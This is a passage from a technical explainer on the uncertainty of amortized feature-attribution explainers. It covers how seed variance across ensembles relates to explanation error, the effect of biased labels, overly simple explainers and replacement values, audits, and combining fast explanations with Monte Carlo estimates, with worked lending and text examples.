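Noise only slows this process. Covert and colleagues prove a convergence bound for linear explainers, and the constant in that bound grows with the noise in the labels. It grows more when the noisy labels belong to inputs whose embeddings have large norms.

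The average label for an input doesn't depend on the seed, so with enough data and training every member approaches the same wrong explanation. Seed variance falls towards zero while the squared shared error settles at *B*. Drawing new labels for each member doesn't help, because the new labels have the same bias.

In experiments on photographs, Covert and colleagues trained explainers on labels from three estimators: KernelSHAP, permutation sampling and SGD-Shapley. SGD-Shapley approximates the KernelSHAP regression solution with small gradient steps, and earlier work had found it biased. Explainers trained on KernelSHAP or permutation sampling labels were more accurate than the labels themselves. For example, training on KernelSHAP labels computed with 512 samples gave explanations about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 20,000 samples. With SGD-Shapley, the explainers did worse than their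 labels on squared error, both correlation measures and sign agreement.

The SGD-Shapley labels often had the lowest squared error of the three, so the accuracy of individual labels is a poor guide to how well an explainer will learn from them. Bias alone doesn't explain the result, because a label's expected squared error is *B* + *N*, and an explainer that fitted the average label perfectly would have an error of only *B*. Probably most of the error in these labels was bias, which left little noise to average out, and the explainers' own fitting errors added to the total. The experiment didn't measure disagreement between seeds.

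Covert and colleagues rescaled some labels to length 1, which they point out also introduces bias. Suppose the target is (1, 0) and the Monte Carlo explanation is equally likely to be (1, 1) or (1, −1), so its average is correct. After rescaling, the labels are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which average to (0.71, 0) instead of (1, 0). This bias keeps the features in the right order, so it matters less to someone who only needs a ranking.

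Detecting label bias requires exact explanations or a different estimator that is known to be unbiased. Learned uncertainty won't reveal the bias, because it measures distance from the same biased labels. The check for shared error that uses two independent Monte Carlo explanations will also miss it if both come from the biased estimator. The check would then measure the explainers' distance from the average label, which they have learned to reproduce, so the measured error would be almost zero.

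### An explainer that is too simple

Unbiased labels don't help if the explainer can't represent the target function. The text explainers of Monteiro Paes and colleagues are linear in the token embeddings, so they can fail in this way. Suppose the embedding of "amazing" has two coordinates, one recording whether "not" comes before it and the other whether "never" does. The word's target attributions might be as follows (the numbers are invented):

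| Phrase | Embedding | Target | Best linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing" | (0, 0) | +0.4 | 0 |
| "not amazing" | (1, 0) | −0.4 | 0 |
| "never amazing" | (0, 1) | −0.4 | 0 |
| "never not amazing" | (1, 1) | +0.4 | 0 |

If the four phrases are equally common, every fully trained linear explainer outputs 0 for all of them, so the seed variance is zero, but the squared error is 0.16 for each phrase. A neural network with a few hidden units could fit all four targets.

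It is unclear how much this affects real text explainers. BERT's embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, and one may already combine the two negations, in which case a linear layer would be enough. An explainer that is too simple would likely produce a low rank correlation like the one on Yelp, but so could noise in the target. The image explainers of Covert and colleagues are much larger, since they adapt a whole vision model and add an attention layer and three further layers. Their error kept falling as the labels became more accurate, so label noise probably limited them more than capacity did.

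The training loss is a check that needs no target explanations. If the explainer can represent the average label, training should bring its loss down to the noise level *N* or below. One can estimate *N* by computing two Monte Carlo explanations for each of a few hundred inputs and taking half their average squared distance. If that distance is 0.10, *N* is 0.05. If the training loss then stops at 0.08, the explainer's average squared error is at least 0.03 even on inputs it has seen. Either the explainer is too simple or its training is unfinished, and training a larger one for longer should show which.

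### Gaps in the training data

All members of the ensemble train on the same inputs, so their training data has the same gaps. On unfamiliar inputs, they may extend a familiar pattern in the same wrong way instead of disagreeing as hoped.

Suppose the explainers train only on restaurant reviews, where "sick" is negative, and then explain a review of a skate park, where the classifier treats "sick" as praise. Let the first coordinate of the embedding represent the word "sick" and the second represent skateboarding. Every linear explainer learns a weight of −0.3 for the first coordinate. The second coordinate is always zero in the training data, so its weight keeps its random initial value, which has a standard deviation of 0.1 across explainers.

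In the new review, "sick" has the embedding (1, 1). The explainers' attributions for it average −0.3, with a variance of 0.01 across seeds. If the target is +0.3, the squared shared error is 0.36, so disagreement accounts for less than 3% of the average squared error. The word "halfpipe", with embedding (0, 1), has the same variance and therefore the same disagreement score, but its squared shared error is only 0.0025 if its target is 0.05.

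Even this small disagreement depends on random initial weights. In one set of experiments, Covert and colleagues trained a network to predict how much each training example contributes to a model's accuracy, starting from a pretrained network with the output layer set to zero. If all the linear explainers in the example started with their weights at zero, they would agree exactly about both words. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, has a similar effect. If each step removes 1% of an unused weight, less than 1% of its initial value remains after 500 steps.

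Some indirect evidence suggests that this choice matters in practice. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares ensembles of predictive models that it uses to generate explanations. Ordinary deep ensembles gave much lower estimates of epistemic uncertainty than DARE ensembles, whose training pushes weights to become larger as long as the model still fits the data. The comparison shows that an ensemble's uncertainty estimate can depend heavily on what training does with weights that the data leave undetermined, but it doesn't establish which estimate was closer to the truth.

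There is little evidence on how explainers perform on unfamiliar inputs. Covert and colleagues found that their explainers remained accurate on photographs they weren't trained on, but those photographs came from the same dataset as the training set. A direct test would train the ensemble without one group of inputs, such as all reviews of one type of business, and then compute target explanations for about a hundred inputs from that group. If the explainers' error rises much more on these inputs than their seed variance does, low disagreement is no reason to trust the explainer on new kinds of input.

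### Targets that misdescribe the model

The explainers can also reproduce the target perfectly and still mislead the user, because every common replacement for an absent feature has drawbacks. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues list seven families of replacements. Some use a fixed value such as zero, some draw values from the data while ignoring the features that are present, and others draw values that are plausible given those features.

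Suppose a lender's data include salary and tax paid, which are always equal once rescaled to average zero. An applicant has a value of 1 for both. One model outputs the salary and ignores tax. A second model does the same but adds 10 if salary is 1 and tax is 0, a combination that never occurs. The two models therefore give identical outputs for all real applicants.

| Model | Replacement for an absent feature | Salary | Tax |
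|---|---|---|---|
| First | Zero | 1 | 0 |
| First | Value implied by the other feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | Zero | 6 | −5 |
| Second | Value implied by the other feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Using the implied value gives half the credit to tax, which the first model never uses. Using zero gives the right answer for the first model, but for the second, the attributions mostly describe the model's output for an impossible applicant. In all four cases, well-trained explainers would agree closely with one another and with their target.

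Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that amortized explainers can approximate their targets well even when the targets conflict. With zero as the replacement, the explainers recovered about 90% of the reference explanation's top one, three or five features. But those explanations agreed poorly with explanations computed with replacements drawn from the data. A user could therefore have two accurate explainers that rank the features of the same case differently.

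Sometimes the model can be adapted to the values that replace missing features. Covert and colleagues replace missing image patches with zeros, but they first fine-tune the classifier on randomly masked images so that its training includes blank patches. The explanation then describes the fine-tuned classifier, which is acceptable if that is the one in use.

Comparing more explanations with the same target can't reveal this problem. One check is to recompute the target for a few dozen inputs with two or three different replacements and see whether the main features stay the same. Another is to explain a model known to ignore a certain feature and see whether that feature gets any credit. A third, popular check is to remove the top-ranked features and measure how much the output changes. This is less conclusive than it seems, because removing a feature also requires a replacement, and the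 test may favor whichever target uses the same one.

### Large attributions

Seed variance depends on the size of the attributions, so a high score can correctly indicate a high squared error and still be a false alarm for someone who only wants to know which features mattered most. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found explanations with both a high squared error and a high rank correlation with the target.

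How often this happens depends on the type of attribution. Shapley values have a fairly consistent scale because they add up to the total change in output. Banzhaf values and LIME mostly compare outputs with about half the features present. In a photograph of a large object, removing one more patch when about half are already gone often changes nothing, so most photographs get tiny attributions and a few get large ones.

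Covert and colleagues found that this distorted what the explainers learned. Their Banzhaf explainers had a lower squared error than the labels they were trained on but ranked the patches less accurately. An explainer could get a low squared error by fitting the few images with large attributions and predicting nearly zero elsewhere. Rescaling the labels to length 1 reversed the result: the rankings were better and the squared error was higher. An ensemble trained on the original labels would probably flag mostly images with large attributions, but nobody has tested this.

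One remedy is to divide the variance by the size of the average attribution:

$$r(x) = \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}_i}{\lVert \bar a \rVert^2 + c}$$

Here Var_*i* is the members' variance for feature *i*, *ā* is their average attribution, and *c* is a small constant. With *c* close to zero, inputs A and B from the earlier example score 0.002 and 0.29. Multiplying all of A's attributions by ten would leave its relative score unchanged. Without *c*, the score could be very large for an input whose attributions are all close to zero, even though the disagreement there doesn't matter.

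The relative score isn't better for every purpose. Someone who adds up attributions over thousands of loan applications to see how much a feature matters overall needs the large attributions to be accurate in absolute terms. To test whether a score measures anything besides the size of the attributions, one can group inputs with known targets by average attribution. If the correlation between score and error disappears within the groups, the score was only measuring size.

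### Several explanations that work equally well

Explainers can disagree without being wrong if their task is to select a small set of features sufficient for the model's prediction, because more than one set may be sufficient. This can't happen with Shapley values, since each input has only one correct set of them. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive if it contains "delicious" or "superb", and a review contains both. If half the members select only the first word and half only the second, each word has a variance of 0.25, yet every member is correct. The error identity doesn't apply because there is no single target.

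The Shapley values in this example are 0.5 for each word, so a Shapley explainer that gave all the credit to one word would be wrong. An estimate from a single random ordering has this error because it gives all the credit to whichever word comes first. With 12 orderings, the estimate for each word still has a standard deviation of 0.14. If each member learns from newly drawn labels, this noise could increase their disagreement about interchangeable words, but that disagreement reflects real error.

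Most of the evidence on feature selection comes from graph neural networks, whose inputs are graphs such as molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) measured how much randomness changed the explanations of the same graphs across five runs. It compared GNNExplainer, which fits a new selection of edges to each graph, with PGExplainer, which is amortized because it trains one network on many graphs. The distance between two explanations is the number of edges that appear in only one of them. On the artificial Tree-Grid graphs, the average distance between explanations made up of the top six edges was 4.39 for GNNExplainer and 1.38 for PGExplainer.

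These distances fell to 2.21 and 0.13 when the explanation also had to produce internal representations in the explained network similar to those for the whole graph. This is probably because several selections led to the same prediction, but fewer also matched the representations. The paper treats the original variation as a sign of spurious explanations. Whether such disagreement is a false alarm depends on what the user wants to know. All the alternatives may be acceptable to someone who asks which edges are sufficient for the prediction, but not to someone who asks how the network arrived at it.

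Explainers can also disagree about features that hardly matter. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied networks that score the edges of a graph, then base their prediction on the high-scoring ones. The explainer is part of the model, so a new seed changes both. They trace the disagreement between seeds to redundancy, meaning parts of an explanation that don't help a user understand the decision. These parts remain because the penalty on large explanations is too weak to remove them.

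*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* suggests which edges' scores vary, although it compares two passes through one network rather than two seeds. It treats the penalty as a budget for the total importance a network can assign. When the budget is large, the edges needed for the prediction get stable high scores, while the scores of many unneeded edges depend on what surrounds them. On artificial graphs where the important edges are known, the variation was mainly in the scores of unimportant edges.

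Making explanations shorter doesn't always make them more stable. Under a very strict budget, accuracy in one type of network fell from at least 95% to 81%, and the scores of important edges became at least as sensitive to their surroundings as those of unimportant edges.

In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues present a case study in which five independently trained networks gave different explanations, which often highlighted irrelevant parts of the graph. Fine-tuning each network to reproduce its own explanation on a second pass made the explanations more similar to each other and closer to human annotations.

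When explainers disagree about redundant edges, the important edges may still be correct, but the redundant ones are a real flaw. Tai and colleagues link redundancy to inaccurate explanations as well as inconsistent ones. The variance of each edge helps show whether the disagreement involves the main edges or only minor ones.

Running the explained model on only the features each member selected can show whether the explanations are interchangeable. If the prediction stays the same every time, the members have probably found different sufficient sets. Any member whose features change the prediction selected the wrong ones.

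### Auditing the accepted explanations

A small audit set can reveal errors caused by biased labels, an overly simple explainer or gaps in the training data. An audit set is a group of inputs for which someone has computed the compute-intensive target explanations. To find wrong explanations on which the explainers agree, it should be a random sample of the inputs whose disagreement fell below the acceptance threshold. Choosing the inputs with the highest disagreement would miss these errors.

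A useful audit can be small. Suppose a user decides in advance that an explanation is bad if its top feature is wrong. If the user checks 59 randomly chosen accepted explanations and finds no bad ones, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all accepted explanations are bad. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 explanations with no bad ones. These limits hold only for inputs from the same source, so a new kind of input requires a new audit.

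The computation required depends on the explained model. Computing 59 target explanations would take about 18 minutes on an A100 GPU at the rate Monteiro Paes and colleagues report for Yelp. For photographs, Covert and colleagues used a million KernelSHAP samples for each of 100 images. That is about 20 times as many model runs as they used to label their training set of 9,469 images with 512 samples each.

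With text, noise in the targets can make a sound explanation look bad. Averaging several runs for each audited review would reduce this problem but take several times as much computation.

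## How does this differ from retraining the explained model or changing the explanation method?

Seed variance comes from retraining the explainer while the explained model stays fixed. Researchers have also measured how explanations vary when they retrain the explained model, rerun a sampling method or switch explanation methods. Each experiment gives several attributions for one input, but only some of these experiments provide evidence about an explanation's error.

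Consider a lender whose model denies a loan to an applicant called Alice, an example from *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. In that paper, SHAP gave her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the three main factors. A second run on the same model gave her savings, checking account and credit history instead. Any of four experiments could produce a contradiction like this:

| What the researcher repeats | What stays fixed | What the variance measures for Alice |
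|---|---|---|
| Training the explainer | The lender's model and the target | How much a fast explanation of her denial depends on the explainer's seed |
| Drawing altered inputs for LIME or SHAP | The lender's model and the method | How much the explanation depends on the random sample |
| Training the lender's model | The data and the explanation method | How much the reasons depend on which model the lender happened to train |
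| Choosing the explanation method | The lender's model | How much the answer depends on what "contribution" means |

Let φ_*m*(*f*, *x*) be the attribution that method *m* would give for model *f* and applicant *x* with unlimited computation. Retraining an explainer or rerunning a sampler changes only the estimate of φ. Retraining the lender's model changes *f*, and switching methods changes *m*, so φ itself changes. The identity that links variance to squared error requires all estimates to have the same φ as their target, so it applies to retrained explainers and rerun samplers but not to retrained models or different methods.

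### Rerunning a sampling method

LIME explains one prediction by fitting a linear model to the explained model's outputs for randomly altered copies of the input. A new random sample of copies gives new coefficients. Schulz, Poyiadzi and Santos-Rodriguez (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations*, separated this effect from uncertainty in the explained model, which was an ensemble of five image classifiers. They divided a photograph into eight regions and ran LIME 100 times on the ensemble's average output, with new altered images each time. They then ran it another 100 times, keeping the altered images the same but taking the outputs from randomly chosen members of the ensemble. The same regions were most and least important in both experiments, but the order of the others was unclear.

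The runs agreed more when each used more altered images. Adding more runs made the measurement of agreement more precise but didn't increase the agreement itself. If two LIME explanations of Alice's denial conflict, the lender should therefore use a larger sample for each explanation. The explanation may still be poor however large the sample is, because LIME's coefficients settle on the best linear fit near Alice's application, and the model may not be close to linear there.

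*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* makes a similar separation for tabular data. One seed controls the training of the explained model, and another controls which 100 rows supply values for absent features. Retraining the model generally changed the explanations more on the smaller datasets, such as German Credit with 988 rows. Redrawing the 100 rows changed them more on the larger ones, which had about 45,000 rows. This is likely because more data makes retrained models more alike but doesn't make a sample of 100 rows less noisy.

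Replacing the random rows with cluster centers made the explanations vary less between runs. However, those explanations could be far from the ones computed with all the training data, because using cluster centers changes the quantity being estimated.

### Retraining the explained model

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, trained 500 neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, changing only the random seed. They explained each prediction by its gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each feature, and compared 24 of the networks in pairs. The table gives the average number of features that two lists of the top five had in common:

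| Dataset | Same applicant, different networks | Different applicants, same network |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1.35 | 1.00 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 3.80 | 2.75 |
| Adult | 4.15 | 2.30 |

On the German Credit dataset, two networks' explanations of the same applicant were barely more alike than one network's explanations of two different applicants. The dataset has only 800 examples, and for 57% of the test applicants, at least two networks made different predictions. Some of the difference between explanations may therefore come from the networks' different predictions.

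Black and colleagues prove that two models can have different gradients even if they always make the same decisions. Let *x* be an applicant's income relative to the average, between −1 and 1, and suppose both models approve applicants with positive scores. The first model's score is *x*. The second model's score is 2 − *x* for incomes above average and −2 − *x* for incomes below it. They make the same decisions, but the gradient is +1 in the first and −1 in the second. If Alice's *x* is −0.5, a slightly higher income would raise her score in the first model and lower it in the second.

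Shapley values are less vulnerable to this construction because they include the jump at zero. With an applicant at +0.5 as the baseline, Alice's income contributes −1 in the first model and −3 in the second, so at least the sign is the same. The results on German Credit may therefore overstate how much Shapley values would change.

Black and colleagues also averaged the gradients within ensembles of 5 to 20 networks, then compared separate ensembles. Agreement rose with ensemble size, and on average ensembling doubled it on the main measures. Agreement rose further when ensembles could abstain if the vote between classes was too close, especially on German Credit, where ensembles of ten abstained on 29% of applicants. The average gradient accurately explains the averaged model, but it explains Alice's denial only if the lender uses the whole ensemble to decide.

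### Which training choices matter

A seed controls several random choices, including the initial weights, data order and dropout. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) varied these three one at a time and all together in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. (The Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models that are about equally accurate.) They trained 100 networks for each setting and compared attributions between networks of similar accuracy that predicted the same class for the same input.

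On tabular data, changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap between top features more than any other single change. Changing everything at once had about the same effect as changing the initial weights alone. The pattern was similar for four attribution methods, but weaker on images. The weaker pattern on images fits Summers and Dinneen's earlier finding that the source of randomness made almost no difference to an image classifier's predictions.

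Either the type of data or the type of network could explain the contrast, because Apicella and colleagues used one architecture for tables and another for images. The networks that differed only in data order or dropout all started from the same initial weights, and a different set might have given a different result. Still, their findings suggest that an ensemble of tabular explainers should vary the initial weights.

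The class of model can affect feature attributions more than the seed does. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, and compared their SHAP rankings only for inputs where all five predicted the same label. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

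One reason a tree and a linear model can get different attributions is that the tree can represent interactions that the linear model can't. Suppose the size of a loan matters only for applicants with low savings. With a tree, loan size can get a large attribution for those applicants and a small one for everyone else. A logistic regression without an interaction term uses the same coefficient for every applicant.

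To predict who earns a high income in the Adult dataset, the tree-based model XGBoost mostly relied on marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. The two models made the same prediction for each of the 200 people examined, but at least one of the top three features differed for 99.5% of them.

Thackshanaramana concludes that randomness in training explains none of the gap, because XGBoost models with different seeds gave identical rankings. This evidence is weak because the models used default settings, under which XGBoost does no random subsampling, so changing the seed probably produced the same model. In a separate comparison, pairs of neural networks had a rank correlation below 0.5 in 34% of cases, compared with 47% to 49% when one of the pair was a linear or tree-based model. For neural networks, retraining within one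 class can therefore cause nearly as much disagreement as changing the class. The main study also used an exact method for trees but KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, and this difference may have added to the gap.

### Why this variance doesn't measure correctness

Suppose the lender rescales income and debt ratio so that each averages zero and higher is better, and the two rescaled values are always equal in its data. Alice has a value of −1 for each. Half of the retrained models compute 0.4 × income and the other half compute 0.4 × debt ratio, so every model gives her a score of −0.4. The exact attributions for income and debt ratio are (−0.4, 0) for the first kind of model and (0, −0.4) for the second.

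The variance of each feature's attribution across the retrained models is 0.04. But if the lender uses a model that relies on income, (−0.4, 0) is exactly right for that model. The average over the retrained models, (−0.2, −0.2), is wrong for every one of them. Now suppose that all the retrained models use income, but a faulty explainer always outputs (0, −0.4). The variance is then zero, even though the explanation gives all the credit to the wrong feature.

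Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score, which is the average rank correlation between the explanations from several models that make the same prediction. When the score for four models was above 0.7, the explanation from a fifth model agreed 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the score was below 0.5. The score therefore predicts whether another model's explanation would be similar. It does not measure error in the explanations, since the SHAP values for the study's tree-based models were exact however low the score was.

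Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking can avoid this conflict. Suppose one model gives income more importance than debt ratio and another does the reverse. A complete ranking has to place one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking has to use the same order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable will be wrong about one of them. Their theorem concerns overall feature importance, but the same argument applies to Alice's attributions.

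One recommendation is to average SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and report a tie if two features are interchangeable. This is a reasonable way to describe the kind of model that the lender's data tends to produce, but it doesn't explain why the deployed model, which stays the same, rejected Alice.

### Sanity checks for explanation uncertainty

*Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye, 2024) proposes two tests of whether the variance of explanations changes as it should. One replaces a model's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and the other trains the model on shuffled labels. Both remove information from the model, so its explanations should become more uncertain.

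On a dataset of California house prices, only ensembles of separately trained networks consistently passed. Flipout, which draws random weights from a learned distribution, gave lower uncertainty as more layers became random. The tests on photographs were less strict because they counted a change in the uncertainty map after randomization as a pass. In one example, the map became almost blank, which suggests the uncertainty fell.

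These tests can reveal a variance that doesn't change when information is missing, but they don't measure the error of an explanation, because even a model with random weights has correct Shapley values. A comparable test for an amortized explainer would shuffle the Monte Carlo explanations among the training inputs. Fully trained linear explainers would fail this test because they have no seed variance when their labels are fixed.

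### Intervals for the best model's explanation

A scientist may care less about the lender's model than about what predicts default among borrowers. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) addresses this case by constructing intervals that should contain the explanation of the best possible model, which is unknown.

One of their methods uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from errors measured on cases with known answers. The steps are:

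1. Draw a model from a prior distribution and treat it as the truth.
2. Use it to generate labels for the real inputs, then train a new model on those labels.
3. Measure the distance between the two models' explanations.
4. Repeat this 100 times and take the 96th smallest distance, for 95% coverage.
5. Train a model on the real data and include every explanation within that distance of its own.

Marx and colleagues tested this on artificial data with three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. They also tested the simpler approach of refitting the model 100 times and using the spread of the explanations:

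| Method | How often the interval contained the true value | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of refitted models | 51% | 0.25 |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |
| Bayesian, with exact samples from the posterior | 95% | 0.97 |

The refitted models agreed too closely. In one example, they all underestimated the importance of the same feature. Explainers can similarly share an error that doesn't show up in their variance. The conformal intervals avoid this by including, for each simulation, the distance between the trained model's explanation and the known truth.

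The guarantee holds on average over models drawn from the prior, so it depends on choosing a sensible prior, which is hard to do for the weights of a neural network. In a test with the wrong prior mean, the Bayesian intervals contained the true value only 75% of the time. The conformal intervals did so 99% of the time, but a wrong prior won't necessarily make them more conservative.

### Explaining the uncertainty of a prediction

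The variance of attributions can also describe which features make a prediction uncertain. This idea comes from Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*. Suppose an ensemble of models scores Alice, and each model's attributions *a_i* add up to its output *y*. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathrm{Var}\Bigl(\sum_i a_i\Bigr) = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(a_i) + \sum_{i \ne j} \mathrm{Cov}(a_i, a_j)$$

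where the variances and covariances are taken across models. The covariance matrix of the attributions thus divides the uncertainty of the prediction among features and pairs of features.

*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* uses only the diagonal of this matrix. The diagonal alone can be misleading for Alice. The income and debt-ratio models both give her a score of −0.4, so the prediction has no variance, but both diagonal entries are 0.04. The two covariance terms, each −0.04, cancel them. Bley and colleagues also describe a summary that adds each feature's covariances to its variance, which gives zero for both of Alice's features.

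The method requires the uncertainty to be the variance of an ensemble's outputs. The attribution method must be linear, so that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions. Each model's attributions must also add up to its output. Shapley values add up to the change from a baseline output, so the matrix describes uncertainty about that change unless all the models have the same baseline output.

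*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* notes that the method fails for LIME and for SHAP estimates based on random sampling. With permutation sampling, for instance, the attributions still add up correctly, but sampling noise increases the diagonal entries, so the method would attribute the sampler's uncertainty to the features.

This interpretation doesn't apply to an ensemble of explainers, because they all explain the same model, whose output has no variance to divide among the features.

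### Changing the explanation method

Rieger and Hansen averaged heatmaps from different explanation methods and called the variance between the methods "epistemic uncertainty". They assumed that each image had one "true" explanation, which every method estimated. They also rescaled the heatmaps to have the same total, which reflected an assumption that all the methods were equally good.

A second version divided each attribution by the standard deviation across methods plus a constant, which gives less weight to regions where the methods disagree. Across the five image classifiers tested, it scored at most 0.5 points higher than a simple average, for example 80.4 rather than 79.9 on Inception.

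The main objection is that different methods may measure different things. Suppose the lender's model adds one point per unit of income, up to a maximum of three points, and Alice has an income of 5. The gradient for income is 0 because a small raise wouldn't change her score. The Shapley value, compared with an income of zero, is 3 because income added three points. Both values are exact, but their average of 1.5 measures neither the effect of a small raise nor the number of points income added.

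No amount of computation would reduce this disagreement, so calling it epistemic is misleading unless the user has chosen one target that all the methods are meant to estimate.

The good scores of Rieger and Hansen's averages don't answer this objection, because removing image regions tests only one meaning of importance.

### Which experiment to run

Someone who has to explain Alice's denial should keep the deployed model fixed. Retraining an amortized explainer with different seeds shows how much its attributions depend on the seed, while rerunning LIME or sampled SHAP shows whether the explanation needs more samples. Neither experiment is necessary for a tree-based model with exact SHAP values.

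A scientist studying which factors predict default should retrain the explained model, preferably on new samples of data and with more than one class of model. They should keep the explanation method and the values that replace absent features the same, so that any differences come from the models. The spread across models may still be too narrow, so intervals like those of Marx and colleagues are safer if a sensible prior is available. A feature that predicts default does not necessarily cause it.

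An auditor who wants to know whether the deployed model relies on sex should keep the model fixed and check whether the finding holds for different attribution methods and replacement values. The auditor has to retrain the model to find out whether the lender's stated reasons would stay the same after routine retraining. Caraker and colleagues argue that SHAP audits for proxy discrimination are unreliable when features are correlated, because the result can change with the training seed. That claim is too strong for an audit of one deployed model, because the model's exact attributions don't depend on what other seeds would have produced. But the auditor would have to repeat the audit whenever the lender retrains the model.

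## What can be done with a flagged explanation, and is an ensemble worth its cost?

A user can withhold a flagged explanation, show it with a warning, recompute it with a Monte Carlo method, or combine the fast and recomputed versions. Combining them gave the most reliable improvement in experiments, but it requires extra runs of the explained model. Running an ensemble to flag explanations also takes computation, and if each member is as large as the explained model, the ensemble can use up most of the computation the fast explainer saved.

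### Withholding or adding a warning

Withholding a flagged explanation takes no further computation and lowers the average error of the explanations that users see. It is a poor choice when someone, such as a rejected loan applicant, needs a reason. If explainers disagree most about unfamiliar inputs, the applicants who are least like the rest will also be the ones who most often get no explanation.

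People's judgments of explanations may also differ from the results of a distance measure. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) tested rules for rejecting explanations that human participants had rated as low-quality. Standard reject rules did about as well as random rejection. REX, a method that learns to reject explanations, beat every alternative by at least 11% at telling low-quality explanations from high-quality ones. Participants found an average of 1.8 features with wrong attributions in low-quality explanations and 0.7 in high-quality ones. Seed variance would need a similar test before anyone used it to predict which explanations people will find wrong.

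A warning keeps the explanation available, but users can easily read too much into it. If the score's correlation with error is 0.5, many warnings will be false alarms and many bad explanations will have no warning. A warning is more helpful if it names the features on which the explainers disagree. For input B in the earlier example, the warning could say that the explainers disagree about whether the second feature raised or lowered the output.

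### Recomputing the explanation

Someone who has already run an ensemble can report the average of its members' attributions. This requires no further runs of the model being explained, but it doesn't remove the error that the members share.

A Monte Carlo explanation can correct errors that the explainers share because it is computed from the explained model itself, but it adds sampling noise. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recomputed flagged explanations with 12 orderings for text and 32 KernelSHAP runs for tabular data. The Monte Carlo explanations were more accurate than the fast ones on UCI-Adult and Yelp but less accurate on UCI-News and Toxigen, where replacing the flagged explanations increased the average error. The UCI-News result is unsurprising because 32 runs are too few for a regression to determine 58 attributions.

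### Combining it with a Monte Carlo explanation

Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore use a weighted average of the two, which they call an "explanation with initial guess":

$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = \lambda\,\mathrm{Amor}(x) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{MC}^n(x)$$

The best weight λ on the fast explanation depends on how accurate each explanation is. Suppose the fast explanation has a squared error of *E*, and the Monte Carlo explanation is right on average, with independent noise of variance *N*. The expected squared error of the combination is λ²*E* + (1 − λ)²*N*. It is smallest at λ = *N*/(*E* + *N*), where it equals *EN*/(*E* + *N*), which is lower than both *E* and *N*.

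For example, if *E* is 0.06 and *N* is 0.03, the fast explanation gets a weight of one third and the combined error is 0.02. If *E* is only 0.01, its weight rises to three quarters and the combined error falls to 0.0075.

The user doesn't know *E* for a new input, but it should be similar for inputs with similar uncertainty scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore fit one weight for each band of scores:

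1. Divide the calibration inputs into bands by their uncertainty score, using quantiles as the boundaries.
2. Compute two separate Monte Carlo explanations for each input. One, MC, is the kind that users will receive. The other, MC′, stands in for the target.
3. In each band, choose the λ that brings the combined explanations closest to MC′ in squared distance.

The solution for a band is

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum (\mathrm{MC} - \mathrm{MC}')\cdot(\mathrm{MC} - \mathrm{Amor})}{\sum \lVert \mathrm{Amor} - \mathrm{MC}\rVert^2}$$

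where the sums run over the calibration inputs in the band. If both Monte Carlo explanations are right on average and their noise is independent, the numerator averages *N* per input and the denominator *E* + *N*, so the formula recovers the best weight. The two explanations must come from separate samples. If someone used the same one twice, the numerator would be zero and the fast explanation would get no weight.

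MC′ can be quite noisy and still be usable, because its noise tends to cancel over a band. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used only 12 orderings for it. Their theorem that the fitted weight is probably close to the best one assumes that MC′ is close to the target. This assumption seems stricter than necessary if the sampler is right on average, although small bands would still give imprecise weights.

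To explain a new flagged input, one looks up the weight for its band. At 80% coverage, only the highest-scoring fifth of the calibration inputs need Monte Carlo explanations, because inputs in the other bands keep their fast explanations. With 1,000 calibration reviews of 100 tokens each, the two sets of 12 orderings for the 200 flagged reviews take about 480,000 model runs.

The combination reduced the average error on all four datasets, including the two where Monte Carlo explanations alone increased it. The worst 5% of explanations also improved. When 20% of the Yelp reviews received combined explanations, the mean squared error of the worst 5% was about 30% lower than with the fast explainer alone. The reduction was larger on the two tabular datasets.

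The rankings improved too. With 20% of the Yelp reviews recomputed, the average rank correlation with the target rose from 0.2 to more than 0.3. With half of them recomputed, the correlation for the worst 5% went from negative to positive. Still, a correlation of 0.3 is low. Some of the remaining error is probably noise in the Yelp target, which recomputation can't remove.

### What the budget formula leaves out

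A user may have a limit *R* on the average number of model runs per explanation. As shown earlier, this average is 1 + (1 − α)*n* at coverage α, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive a minimum coverage of

$$\alpha \ge \frac{n + 1 - R}{n}$$

If recomputing an explanation takes 32 runs and the average may not exceed 10 runs per explanation, coverage must be at least (33 − 10)/32, or about 72%. The user can then recompute up to about 28% of the explanations.

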